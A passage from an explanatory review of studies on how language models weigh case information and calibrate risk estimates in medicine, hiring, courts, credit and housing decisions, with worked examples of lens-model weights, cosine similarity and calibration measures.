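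| Share choosing the rarer diagnosis (21 cases) | Without the detail | With the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.0% | 27.8% |
| All 22 models | 1.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.1% | 59.4% |

The detail has some relevance, since a fever after a trip to Nigeria is a good reason to test for malaria. But the question asked for the most probable diagnosis, and physicians on the research team had reviewed the cases to make sure that the detail did not make the rarer diagnosis the most likely. The detail misled the clinicians too, who were right 86% of the time without it and only 55% with it.

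The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning, which probably made the models look worse. The models also did better when told to give priority to how common each disease is. Over all 100 cases in the study, this instruction reduced how often the three strongest models chose the rarer diagnosis from 51% to 26%.

### Steady answers that don't fit together

Some irrelevant changes have no visible effect. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026), 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, answered questions from Poland's disability assessment boards about invented descriptions of people with autism, ADHD and similar conditions. In some cases, the researchers varied whether the person's difficulties were spread evenly through the description or put at the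 start. In others, they varied whether an attached photograph showed an unhappy expression or a neutral or happy one. Neither change significantly affected the experts' or the models' answers.

The samples were small, and the researchers concede that the changes may have been too subtle. Reordering paragraphs in a long developmental report is a milder change than opening a short case with a patient coughing up blood.

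Each rater also scored the person's functioning from 1 to 5 and decided whether the person needed constant or long-term care, a decision that can bring substantial benefits. The two judgments should be related, but the researchers found no significant relationship between them among either the experts or the models. They seem to have compared raters with one another and found that those who gave lower scores overall did not grant support more often. If so, each rater may still have granted it to the people they scored lowest.

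Physicians and psychologists scored functioning about the same, but on average physicians granted support in 3.7 of their ten cases and psychologists in 5.4. The models granted it about as often as the physicians did. The Polish rule refers to "basic life needs". Most psychologists counted communication and relationships among these, while most physicians and models applied the term mainly to eating, washing, dressing and moving about. Rewording the files would not reveal this disagreement, because each group can apply its own reading of the rule consistently.

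Similarly, a model can choose consistently within each case without following one principle across cases. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, gave eight models ten pairs of homeless households, based on records from St. Louis. For each pair, the model had to assign one household to transitional housing, which is scarce and comes with long-term support, and the other to an emergency shelter. It could favor the household more likely to become homeless again or the one more likely to do well.

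Each model judged each pair ten times and mostly made the same choice each time. But it favored the more vulnerable household in some pairs and the less vulnerable one in others. Members of the public had done much the same in an earlier experiment with these pairs.

When the prompt contained only the predicted risk of a return to homelessness, GPT-3.5 almost always favored the households at higher risk, and the other seven models almost always favored those at lower risk. Without that prediction, the models may have followed some other rule, such as one about children or income, which would look incoherent if their choices were sorted by risk.

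Models were less steady in a more realistic task, in which Pokharel and colleagues used two small models to rank real households by need. The models compared about 40% of all possible pairs, using the households' answers to intake questionnaires, and an algorithm turned the results into a full ranking. The researchers did this twice with each model for each of three groups: 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. The correlation between a model's two rankings of the same group ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, so a household's place in the queue would have depended heavily on which run the city used.

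## How language models weigh the information in a case

Researchers can find out how much each fact in a case affects a model's answers by fitting a formula to those answers, as Goldberg did with the psychologists' ratings, and reading off the weights. Psychologists call this policy capturing. Running a case again or rewording it shows only whether the model's answer stays the same.

### Fitting a formula to a model's answers

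A researcher gives the language model several hundred cases described by the same cues and fits a regression to its decisions. As in the lens model, she then fits a second regression to what later happened to the same people and compares the two sets of weights. If she fits the second regression to an institution's past decisions instead, the comparison shows only whether the language model weighs the cues as the institution did, not whether its weights predict outcomes well.

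The weights are comparable only if the cues are on the same scale. In the formula for the 24-year-old's risk of rearrest, a year of age had a weight of −0.05, a prior conviction 0.2 and a felony charge 0.3. Suppose the standard deviations among defendants are 12 years, 4 convictions and 0.48 for the felony cue. Multiplying gives weights of −0.6, 0.8 and 0.14. Now suppose a regression fitted to a language model's decisions gives −0.1, 0.4 and 1.0 on that scale, so the model relies mostly on the charge. The usual measure of similarity between two sets of weights, a and b, is the cosine:

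cosine = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + a₃²) × √(b₁² + b₂² + b₃²))

The cosine here is 0.52 / (1.01 × 1.08), or 0.48. A cosine of 1 means that the two judges weigh the cues in the same proportions, 0 means that their weights are unrelated, and a negative value means that they mostly read the cues in opposite directions.

If the cues are uncorrelated, the cosine equals G, the lens model's measure of how well a judge's weights match the right ones. With correlated cues, G can be well above the cosine because judges with different weights can still make similar predictions.

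A weighted sum of the cues describes human judgments well. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) summarizes research showing that nonlinear reactions to cues typically explain only a small part of the variance in those judgments. Each study of language models has to check whether the same holds for them.

### Freelancers and heart patients

In real files, cues tend to occur together, which makes it hard to tell which one the judge used. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, avoided this problem by inventing the candidates. They combined the attribute values in every possible way, producing 10,800 software developers and 16 project descriptions. They work for Malt, an online marketplace for freelancers that uses the model they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model rated the chance of hiring for all 172,800 pairings on a 10-point scale, three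 times each. The rating changed between runs for only 2.5% of pairings.

A weighted sum of the attributes explained 90% of the variance in the ratings, which corresponds to an Rs of 0.95, compared with an average of 0.80 for human judges. A random forest, which can also pick up combinations of attributes, explained 93%, so combinations added little. The table shows how much the rating fell when a strong candidate differed in one respect.

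| Difference from the strong candidate | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| One year of experience instead of the required five | −2.25 |
| No past projects, ratings or badge on the platform | −1.2 |
| Different programming skills from those required | −0.7 |
| Prefers remote work for an on-site project | −0.5 |
| Closely related skills | −0.3 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |

Together, these weights imply that the model would rank an experienced developer with the wrong skills and no record on the platform (−1.9) above a well-reviewed one with the right skills and one year of experience (−2.25). It also penalized candidates for charging less than the client offered, about as much as for a skills mismatch. One explanation it generated included the possibility that a low rate indicated limited experience, although the profile already stated the years of experience.

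Female and Arabic-sounding first names made almost no difference on average, but they slightly changed the effect of other cues. Having no record on the platform lowered the ratings of men with Arabic-sounding names by 0.07 points more than those of other candidates, while a lack of experience lowered them by 0.07 points less. The model relied more on demographic cues when it ranked candidates side by side than when it rated them one at a time, so an audit of ratings may not apply to rankings. The study has no data on how any freelancer performed and only proposes a comparison with human recruiters, so it shows how the model weighs cues but not whether it weighs them well.

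Different models can give the same facts very different weights. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) fitted regressions that explained 68% to 88% of the variance in three older models' estimates of cardiovascular risk. Dividing a condition's weight by the weight of one year of age gives the number of years of aging that would change a model's estimate by the same amount.

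| Condition | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 19 years | 13 years | 8 years |
| Chronic kidney disease | 16 years | 8 years | 9 years |
| Atrial fibrillation | 9 years | 12 years | 11 years |

If two patients are alike except that one has diabetes and the other has atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), GPT-4 would put the patient with diabetes at higher risk, while Gemini would put the patient with atrial fibrillation higher. This disagreement is pattern noise between models, and it could occur even if each model gave the same ranking every time.

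### Weights like a court's

Weller and Barkett compared ten models with the European Court of Human Rights on 1,000 cases about the right to a fair trial. The court had found a violation in half of them. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case into 45 yes-or-no cues, such as delay and access to a lawyer. A regression on these cues predicted the court's decisions with an AUC of only 0.71, so the cues leave out much of what influenced the judges.

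The cosine similarity between a model's weights and the court's ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast were all above 0.82, while Mistral Large, DeepSeek-v3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano were near zero or below. Neither a model's price nor its performance on general benchmarks predicted how closely it matched the court. GPT-5.4-mini matched most closely and GPT-5.4-nano least, though both came from the same company.

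Models with weights closer to the court's also agreed with more of its decisions. The cosine between a model's weights and the court's had a correlation of 0.85 with accuracy, over 30 results from ten models under three sets of instructions. The lens model equation implies roughly this pattern, since the cues predict the court equally well whichever model is judging. Accuracy here means agreement with the court, so the correlation does not show whether the court decided correctly.

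Weller and Barkett then added the court's weights to the prompt, describing each cue as a strong, moderate or weak indicator. This moved eight of the ten models closer to the court, and three of the gains were statistically significant.

| Model | Cosine without guidance | Cosine when told the court's weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
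| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.06 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.21 | 0.70 |

The two weakest models in the table improved greatly when given a paragraph of instructions on which facts mattered to this court. For some models, then, the problem was simply that they lacked this information.

Another version of the prompt showed each model how its weights differed from the court's and asked it to correct the differences. Claude Haiku improved slightly more than before, but Grok's cosine fell from 0.84 to 0.50, so this feedback can make a model worse if it already weighs the cues well.

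### Steady use of the wrong weights

The same method gave much worse results on German Credit, a public file of 1,000 bank customers, 700 labeled "good" and 300 "bad". Weller and Barkett tested five models on a balanced set of 600, where guessing would be right half the time. A regression was right on 71.5% of customers it had not been fitted to.

| Model | Accuracy | Rated "good" | Cosine | Cosine when told the weights | AUC for predicting the model's own decisions |
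|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.5% | 9.2% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 52.5% | 5.5% | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 48.8% | 37.5% | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.3% | 68.0% | −0.03 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 44.2% | 50.5% | −0.25 | −0.06 | 0.94 |

The models seem to have consistently applied the wrong weights. A formula could predict each model's decisions far better than any formula could predict the labels (AUC of 0.78), yet the decisions were about as accurate as coin tosses. GPT-5.4-nano was less accurate than chance by a statistically significant margin, and reversing all its decisions would have made it 55.8% accurate.

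The AUC in the last column can differ greatly, however, from the lens model's Rs, which is the correlation between a model's decisions and the formula's scores. DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini both have an AUC of 0.93. But if the formula's scores follow bell curves of equal width among the customers each model accepted and those it rejected, Rs is about 0.70 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.43 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's Rs is lower because it rejected nearly everyone, and decisions that are nearly all the same cannot follow a graded score closely. Neither AUC nor Rs measures how often a model would repeat its answer to the same customer. Still, largely random decisions could not produce an AUC above 0.90 on customers the formula had not seen, so the obvious reading is right that the models were steady.

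The other half depends on what the labels record, which seems to be who repaid. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of such files, the bank had approved a loan for everyone in this one, between 1973 and 1975, so the labels cannot separate approvals from refusals. R Documentation's *Credit Score Data From a South German Bank* describes what appears to be the same data as 700 good payers and 300 bad payers. Weller and Barkett instead treat the labels as the bank's decisions, which may reflect the prejudices of its loan officers. If the labels do record repayment, the models are being tested against real outcomes, which is a fairer test of whether they predict well.

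It also weakens one of Weller and Barkett's explanations. They suggest that models learned the court's weights because the court follows published doctrine, whereas old credit decisions mixed sound judgment with prejudices the law has since rejected. If the labels record repayment, the regression's weights reflect which borrowers repaid, not how loan officers judged them.

The file also leaves out applicants the bank had turned away as too risky. If the bank lent to people without steady jobs only when they had savings, steady work would matter less among its borrowers than among applicants in general. A model that weighted steady work sensibly for applicants would then appear to give it too much weight.

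The popular release of the file, which Weller and Barkett cite, also describes some of its categories wrongly. This doesn't hurt a regression, which uses only the codes and estimates from the data how each relates to repayment, but a language model reads the descriptions. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) reports that 88.3% of the people listed as having "no checking account" are good customers, compared with half of those whose accounts are overdrawn. That could be a real pattern or a mislabeled category. Either way, a model that sensibly treated having no account as a warning sign would be wrong about most of these people.

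This might also explain why telling the models the weights helped so little. When the prompt described the important cues as strong indicators, the models did rely on them more. The checking account's share of the weight rose from 0.18 to 0.35 on average, and the shares for loan duration and loan amount also rose. Yet no cosine exceeded 0.21, so the models still didn't resemble the regression, probably because they were reading some of the categories backwards. Nobody has tested this, but rerunning the study on the corrected release of the file would be a simple test. Weller and Barkett acknowledge that the task may just be hard for language models.

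The models did not adopt every weight listed in the prompt. The regression gave a share of 0.13 to whether the customer was a foreign worker, but the models' share for this cue fell in four of the five cases after the prompt listed the regression's weights. Weller and Barkett think the models may have resisted using a cue that discrimination law protects, but they can't rule out that the models were unable to follow the instructions. An auditor who relied on a model's own account of its reasons would have been misled. Claude Haiku called foreign-worker status a strong factor in 57% of cases, but the formula fitted to its decisions gave the cue less weight than the regression did.

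Grok overcorrected when the prompt included feedback that it was rating too few customers as good. The historical share was 70%, but Grok then rated 99.5% of customers as good.

### Cues read backwards

A model may weigh a case wrongly because it never picked up the relevant information or because it used that information badly. With open models, researchers can distinguish the two by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the right answer from the model's internal states. If the probe's predictions are right where the model's answers are wrong, the information was there and the model failed to use it.

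Laubrock did this with six open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. The main task was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text. This task is very different from predicting rearrest, but the correct answers were certain and the models could not have seen most of the texts in training. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, and so did simple word counts, but the models' own answers were often near or below chance.

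Laubrock fitted the lens model to 300 short chat messages, using 34 text properties, such as word length and readability, as cues. After the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, G was between −0.49 and −0.61 in four of the models. These models treated long words, adjectives and nouns as signs of AI writing, but the human writers used more of them in these messages. Laubrock suspects the models relied on an outdated stereotype, because earlier chatbots wrote formally, while the AI messages came from recent models instructed to sound like a friend in a group chat.

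Assistant training usually made the weights worse. In Gemma 3 12B, it raised the correlation between average word length and the answer "AI" from −0.04 to 0.24. Qwen3 already weighted the cues wrongly before assistant training (G of −0.53), while OLMo 2 improved with it, to a G of 0.37. On a different task, judging whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true, the same kind of training corrected several models' wrong answers. So the training can improve or worsen how a model uses what it has learned.

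Laubrock also tested models on 1,600 hotel reviews, half of them fakes written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. Gemma 3 4B's G fell from 0.83 to 0.26 after assistant training, while Qwen3's rose from 0.17 to 0.53. After training, every model classified long, detailed reviews as genuine, although length was almost unrelated to whether a review was genuine. The models made no use of how often the writer used words such as "I", which was the most useful single cue.

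Putting 16 solved examples in the prompt improved most of the models' answers about the chat messages, but the assistants still did worse than the raw models they came from. Training on solved cases was riskier. Laubrock fine-tuned a raw OLMo 2 model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 correctly labeled news texts. The labeled texts improved its answers about newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed its answers about chat messages, because the features that mark AI writing in the news mark human writing in chats. Similarly, a model trained on actual outcomes from a hospital's intensive care unit could in principle give reversed predictions on its general wards.

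The gap between what a model encodes and what it uses also appears in predictions about patients. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four open models encoded both a patient's risk and the clinical costs at stake, in a form that a linear formula could recover, but failed to combine the two in their decisions. All of this evidence comes from open models, most of them much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and Laubrock notes that the effect might be weaker or absent in larger models.

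### Predictions that don't depend on the numbers

Policy capturing assumes that the model's answers follow some stable function of the cues. This assumption may fail, leaving no weights to recover, when the model has to learn the task from a table of solved cases in its prompt. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) compared a language model's predictions with those of 252 standard statistical models. With only two cues, the language model behaved like a method that looks up the most similar solved cases and copies their outcomes, and such methods matched 91% to 92% of its predictions. With many cues, none of the 252 matched more than 64.8%. For comparison, two unrelated sets of yes-or-no answers would match on 50% of cases if half the answers in each set were "yes". Changing the format of the table or the precision of the numbers did not explain the model's poor performance.

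In *Noise-Response Calibration*, Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026) tested whether the model's accuracy depends on the numbers at all. They gave GPT-5-mini 20 solved examples from each of 159 public datasets and had it predict the outcome for new rows. Then they added random errors to the numeric columns, at several levels from mild to severe, and ran each level five times. They measured the level of error by the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. At 20 decibels, the errors have 1% of the column's variance, so for ages with a standard deviation of 12 years, the typical error is 1.2 years. At 0 decibels, it is 12 years.

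Accuracy should fall as errors in the input grow, but it fell significantly in only 49 of the 138 datasets with a categorical outcome and 5 of the 21 with a numerical one. When Khomiakov and Frellsen instead corrupted the words in four sets of reviews and financial news, accuracy fell in all four.

For heart failure patients, accuracy dropped by about 4.5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the variance of the errors, but for thoracic surgery patients it did not drop significantly. The errors also made no difference on the German Credit dataset, which fits with the models' poor performance there.

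A model whose accuracy holds steady when the numbers are corrupted may still have used the case. It could have relied on categorical columns, which the researchers did not corrupt. If the numbers barely help to answer the question, corrupting them would have little effect on any method's accuracy. The prompts also showed at most ten columns. Accuracy changed in only one of 17 datasets with more than 50 columns, compared with 23 of 48 with ten or fewer, perhaps because the prompts left out the useful columns. Running a regression on the same corrupted rows would help to distinguish these explanations. If the regression's accuracy fell and the language model's did not, the language model was leaving useful numbers unused.

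On clean data, the model's median accuracy was 62% on the insensitive datasets and 69% on the others. Its accuracy also varied less from run to run on the insensitive datasets, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points compared with 4.2. Both differences could be due to chance, but one would expect less variation from a model that gives nearly the same answers whatever the numbers are.

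## Whether predicted probabilities match what happens

A model can rank people correctly and still give the wrong probability for each of them. This matters when somebody acts on the number itself, as a court does if it detains everyone whose estimated risk is 40% or higher. Language models often have this problem. Their rankings of patients can be good while their probabilities are more than ten times too high, and rewording the prompt can change the probabilities a lot. A hospital can correct the probabilities if it knows what happened to its own patients, but this doesn't improve a poor ranking.

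### Two doctors with the same ranking

Suppose two doctors estimate the risk of death for the same ten patients. They rank the patients in the same order, but each of Doctor B's estimates is twice Doctor A's.

| Patients | Deaths | Doctor A's estimate | Doctor B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 (20%) | 20% | 40% |
| 5 | 2 (40%) | 40% | 80% |

Both doctors have an AUC of 0.62, because the AUC depends only on how each doctor ranks the patients. But if the hospital classifies everyone with a predicted risk above 50% as likely to die, Doctor A flags nobody and Doctor B flags five people, three of whom survive.

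A reliability curve shows the difference by plotting predicted probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal, as Doctor A's do. Doctor B's points lie below it, with an observed frequency of 20% for predictions of 40%, and 40% for predictions of 80%.

Doctor A's ECE is zero. Doctor B predicted one death too many in the first group and two too many in the second, so the ECE is 3/10, or 0.30. Doctor A's Brier score is 0.20, which is the error that remains even when every risk is right. Doctor B's is 0.30, and the extra 0.10 is the average of 0.2² and 0.4², the squared gaps between predicted and actual death rates in the two groups. The Brier score depends on both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart.

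The calibration slope and intercept show what kind of error a judge makes. A statistician converts each estimate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fits a logistic regression to the deaths:

log-odds of death = a + b × log-odds of the estimate

The ideal slope, b, is 1. According to *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), a slope below 1 means that the estimates are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are too close to the average. To get the intercept, the statistician fixes the slope at 1 and fits only a, which is negative if the estimates are too high overall. Doctor B's estimates have a slope of 0.55 and an intercept of −1.50, so they are both too extreme and too high overall.

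### Three ways to get a probability

A user can get a probability from a model by asking for a number, reading its token probabilities, or running the same question many times and counting how often it gives each answer. The three methods can give very different figures for the same patient.

Suppose a model correctly estimates that a patient has a 20% risk of dying. If the prompt asks for a number, the model should write "20%". If it asks whether the patient will die, the best answer is "no", which is right four times out of five. A model that always gives the best answer will write "no" in every run, and its token probability for "yes" will be close to zero. The share of "yes" answers across runs and the token probability for "yes" match the patient's risk only if the model answers "yes" in proportion to that risk.

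Counting also needs many runs when risks are small. If a model answers "yes" 2% of the time, there is an 82% chance that ten runs will all give "no". *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) combines counting with stated numbers by averaging the confidence stated in the runs that gave the most common answer. Model outputs also convey doubt through words such as "probably". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) converts these words into probabilities and compares them with the other three signals.

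Language models tend to reuse a few numbers when they state their confidence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer test questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Three ratings accounted for 78% to 92% of each model's responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of the questions, and only 79% of those answers were correct. The ratings measured confidence in the models' own answers, not the risk of events in people's lives, but if a model's risk estimates cluster in the same way, many patients will have the same estimate, and moving a cut-off from just below a common estimate to just above it will change the results greatly.

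The token probability of an answer depends on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five open models fixed and measured the probability of each answer after different prompts. The average was 0.15 after the question alone and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence rating. They then compared token probabilities with stated confidence on four sets of questions. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, which of the two was better calibrated depended on the prompt, so a finding that one method beats the other may hold only for the prompt used.

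*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's token probabilities were overconfident when it classified Florida voters by their names, with an expected calibration error of 0.16.

### Raw models and chat assistants

In 2024, Cruz and colleagues tested 17 models on predicting whether people in the US census earned more than $50,000, given ten facts such as age and occupation. They posed this as a multiple-choice question and averaged the probabilities of the two options over both orders. Raw models were underconfident, with scores bunched around 50%. Models trained as chat assistants were overconfident, with many scores near 0 or 100%, which are wrong for most people because ten facts can't settle what someone earns. One explanation is that assistant training teaches a model to commit to the more likely answer, as in the example of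 the patient with a 20% risk.

When prompted for a number between 0 and 1, most assistants were better calibrated but ranked cases slightly less accurately.

| Model | ECE, multiple choice | ECE, stated number | AUC, multiple choice | AUC, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (assistant) | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (assistant) | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B (assistant) | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
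| Yi 34B (assistant) | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3 70B (raw) | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

A logistic regression fitted to data on 1.5 million other people had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03. For each of the five census questions, at least one language model was well calibrated, but it was a different model each time. Good calibration on one question is therefore weak evidence that a model will be well calibrated on another.

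Language models can be overconfident, but their probabilities can also be consistently too low or too high. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 31 datasets from medicine, finance and other fields. The median ECE was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for a small Llama model. Many of the reliability curves lay entirely above the diagonal, where predictions are too low, or entirely below it, where they are too high. The models often identified which facts raised the chance of an outcome but misestimated how common the outcome was.

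### Hospital patients in 2026

The same thing happens with newer models. In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested a decision model built on Qwen3.5-9B, a language model released in 2026. They had adapted it using notes from the same hospital database that supplied the test patients. One day into each hospital stay, the model estimated the patient's chance of dying before discharge. Its AUC was 0.93, but its average estimate was 31.2%, while only 2.6% of the patients died. The ECE was 0.286, equal to the gap between those two percentages, which means the estimates were too high at every level of risk. The original Qwen model did worse, with an ECE of 0.43. Yet the adapted model was well calibrated on three sets of medical exam questions, with ECEs of 0.03 to 0.06.

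Changing the wording of a prompt can change such estimates a lot. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* had Qwen3-8B predict from discharge summaries which cancer patients would die within 90 days. The model gave 69% of patients a score above 50% with one wording and 36% with another. Only 16% of the patients died. The AUC changed much less, from 0.83 to 0.86.

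Language models can produce good probabilities when the prompt shows them how common the outcome is. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated how often an AI agent would succeed on cybersecurity tasks, after seeing the success rates of the other agents. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. Estimating these rates is easier than predicting whether one patient will die, because the answer is a rate and the prompt contains similar rates.

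### What a 50% cut-off does to patients

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, compared a language model with a trained model on 435 intensive care patients with bleeding in the brain, of whom 86 (19.7%) died in the hospital. The language model was GPT-5.3 Instant, used through the ChatGPT website in March 2026. The trained model was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees and was fitted to 1,016 other patients from the same hospitals. Both received the same 18 facts about each patient from admission, such as pupil size and responses to speech.

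The researchers tried four prompts: a plain one, one with solved examples, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with both. The examples were all patients who had died. The next table shows the results if the hospital treated every estimate of 50% or more as a prediction of death. The counts are approximate because they were calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Predicted to die | Survived despite the prediction | Deaths missed |
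|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 237 | 154 | 3 |
| Examples | 301 | 216 | 1 |
| Reasoning | 200 | 123 | 9 |
| Examples and reasoning | 192 | 115 | 9 |
| Trained model | 67 | 17 | 36 |

With the plain prompt, the hospital would predict death for more than half of the patients, and about two-thirds of the patients predicted to die would survive. If the prediction only triggers closer monitoring, these errors waste staff time. If doctors use it to decide whether to continue aggressive treatment, patients who would have survived could die. The trained model has the opposite problem at a 50% cutoff. It misses 36 of the 86 deaths because many patients who die had an estimated risk well below 50%.

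Kuo and colleagues also looked for a cut-off that balanced the two kinds of error. It was 0.16 for the trained model and between 0.74 and 0.88 for the language model, depending on the prompt. They call these cut-offs optimal under the Youden index, which is the share of deaths correctly predicted plus the share of survivals correctly predicted, minus 1. But in their own results, a cut-off of 0.5 scores higher on that index for three of the four prompts. The higher cut-offs are better described as the points where the two shares are about equal.

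The study includes no calibration analysis, but combining its results at the two cut-offs gives a rough reliability curve for the plain prompt.

| Language model's estimate | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 198 | 3 (2%) |
| 50% to 85% | 88 | 18 (20%) |
| 86% or higher | 149 | 65 (44%) |

If the model were calibrated, at least 128 of the 149 patients in the last row would have died. The ECE over these three groups is at least 0.2. The groups are in the right order, though, since each has a much higher death rate than the one before.

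The model received all 435 patients in one batch, so it may have scored them partly by comparing them with one another. A doctor who asks about one patient at a time might get different probabilities.

### Scores pulled toward the middle

Language models can also give too few extreme scores. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) studied a test for dementia in which older people draw a clock showing ten past eleven and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). They gave GPT-5 and three other models the scoring rules and 597 drawings, about 100 for each score.

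GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0. Of the 100 that deserved a 5, it gave 60 a 4 and only 22 a 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet showed the same pattern more strongly. Some of this would happen with any imperfect rater, since errors at either end of the scale can only move scores toward the middle. A fairer comparison is with an image model trained on scored drawings, which scored 25.6% of the drawings too close to the middle, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5.

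Adding scored examples reduced the effect but did not remove it. With 30 scored drawings in the prompt, five for each score, GPT-5 scored 52% of the best drawings correctly, up from 22%. Its accuracy on the worst drawings rose only from 35% to 41%. Removing the medical terms from the prompt, in case they were making the model cautious, cut its accuracy on the best drawings to 5%.

These errors affect who gets sent for further tests. The screening rule counts a score of 3 or lower as possible impairment. GPT-5 wrongly gave such scores to 19% of the unimpaired drawings, GPT-5.4 to 55% and Gemini to 72%. The researchers suspect that the models learned to avoid extreme scores from human raters during training, but they did not test this.

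### Whether correcting the numbers afterwards is enough

It is tempting to dismiss miscalibration because a simple formula can correct it. The usual method, Platt scaling, keeps the model as it is and replaces each estimate:

corrected log-odds = a + b × log-odds of the estimate

For Doctor B, fitting both numbers to the ten patients gives a = −1.16 and b = 0.55. The formula turns 40% into 20% and 80% into 40%, which match the rates observed in those patients. Lee and colleagues did the same for predictions of hospital deaths, and the ECE fell from 0.286 to 0.007 with no change in the AUC. Fitting to about 50 local patients was enough to lower the ECE to 0.03, although a model that gave everyone a risk of zero would have scored 0.026.

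So the argument is right in principle, but it assumes that the hospital knows its own patients' outcomes. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* tried a correction that didn't use outcomes, predicting death whenever a patient's score was above the average for that type of cancer. The rule still predicted death for 36% of patients. Corrections may not carry over from one task to another. Lee and colleagues fitted one on medical exam questions, and it raised the ECE on diagnosis questions from 0.071 to 0.112.

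Hospitals can usually find out who died, but courts and employers learn outcomes only for the people they release or hire. Their corrections would therefore have the same gap as the German credit file, which leaves out applicants the bank rejected.

The prompt and the model also have to stay the same. Suppose Doctor B stops doubling risks after the hospital has fitted the formula. The new estimates of 20% and 40% are correct, but the formula wrongly lowers them to 13% and 20%. A language model's estimates could shift like this when someone edits the prompt or the provider updates the model. Kuo and colleagues could not identify the exact version behind the ChatGPT website, so a hospital using the site today cannot know whether the study's cut-offs still apply.

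Putting solved examples in the prompt can also correct the predicted probabilities, but it can make the model worse at ranking patients by risk. In the cancer study, five examples cut the share of patients predicted to die from 36% to 18%, close to the true 16%. But the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.82 when the examples were similar patients, and slightly further when they were random ones. The model's estimates rose with the number of deaths among the examples, even when the examples were unrelated to the patient. *TRIAGE* (2026) and *CURA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on outcomes can improve the calibration of clinical predictions without worsening the ranking.

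This kind of correction cannot improve the ranking, because it gives the same new estimate to everyone who had the same old one and keeps everyone else in the same order. For the patients with brain bleeding, the language model's AUC was between 0.86 and 0.87, compared with 0.91 for the trained model. At the balanced cut-offs, the language model with the plain prompt correctly flagged 65 of the 86 patients who died and wrongly flagged 84 survivors. The trained model correctly flagged 71 and wrongly flagged 60.

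The clock scores have a similar limit. GPT-5 gave its top score to 22 drawings that deserved it and to 26 that deserved a 4, so relabeling its scores cannot separate the two groups.

Applying the same correction to everyone's scores also leaves differences between groups. In the census study, the Mixtral 8x22B assistant scored Black people 0.17 lower on average than Asian people with the same actual chance of a high income. Correcting each group separately could close that gap, but it would require outcome data for each group and make race part of the calculation.

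A model's scoring scale may even change from person to person. In pilot tests for *Do Clinician-Scored Examples Help LLMs Code ADOS-2 from Hour-Long Transcripts?* (2026), a paper on autism assessment, model scores put a single child's behaviors in a sensible order, but the same score meant different things for different children, so a single formula cannot correct the scores.

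## How accurate language models are against simple statistical models

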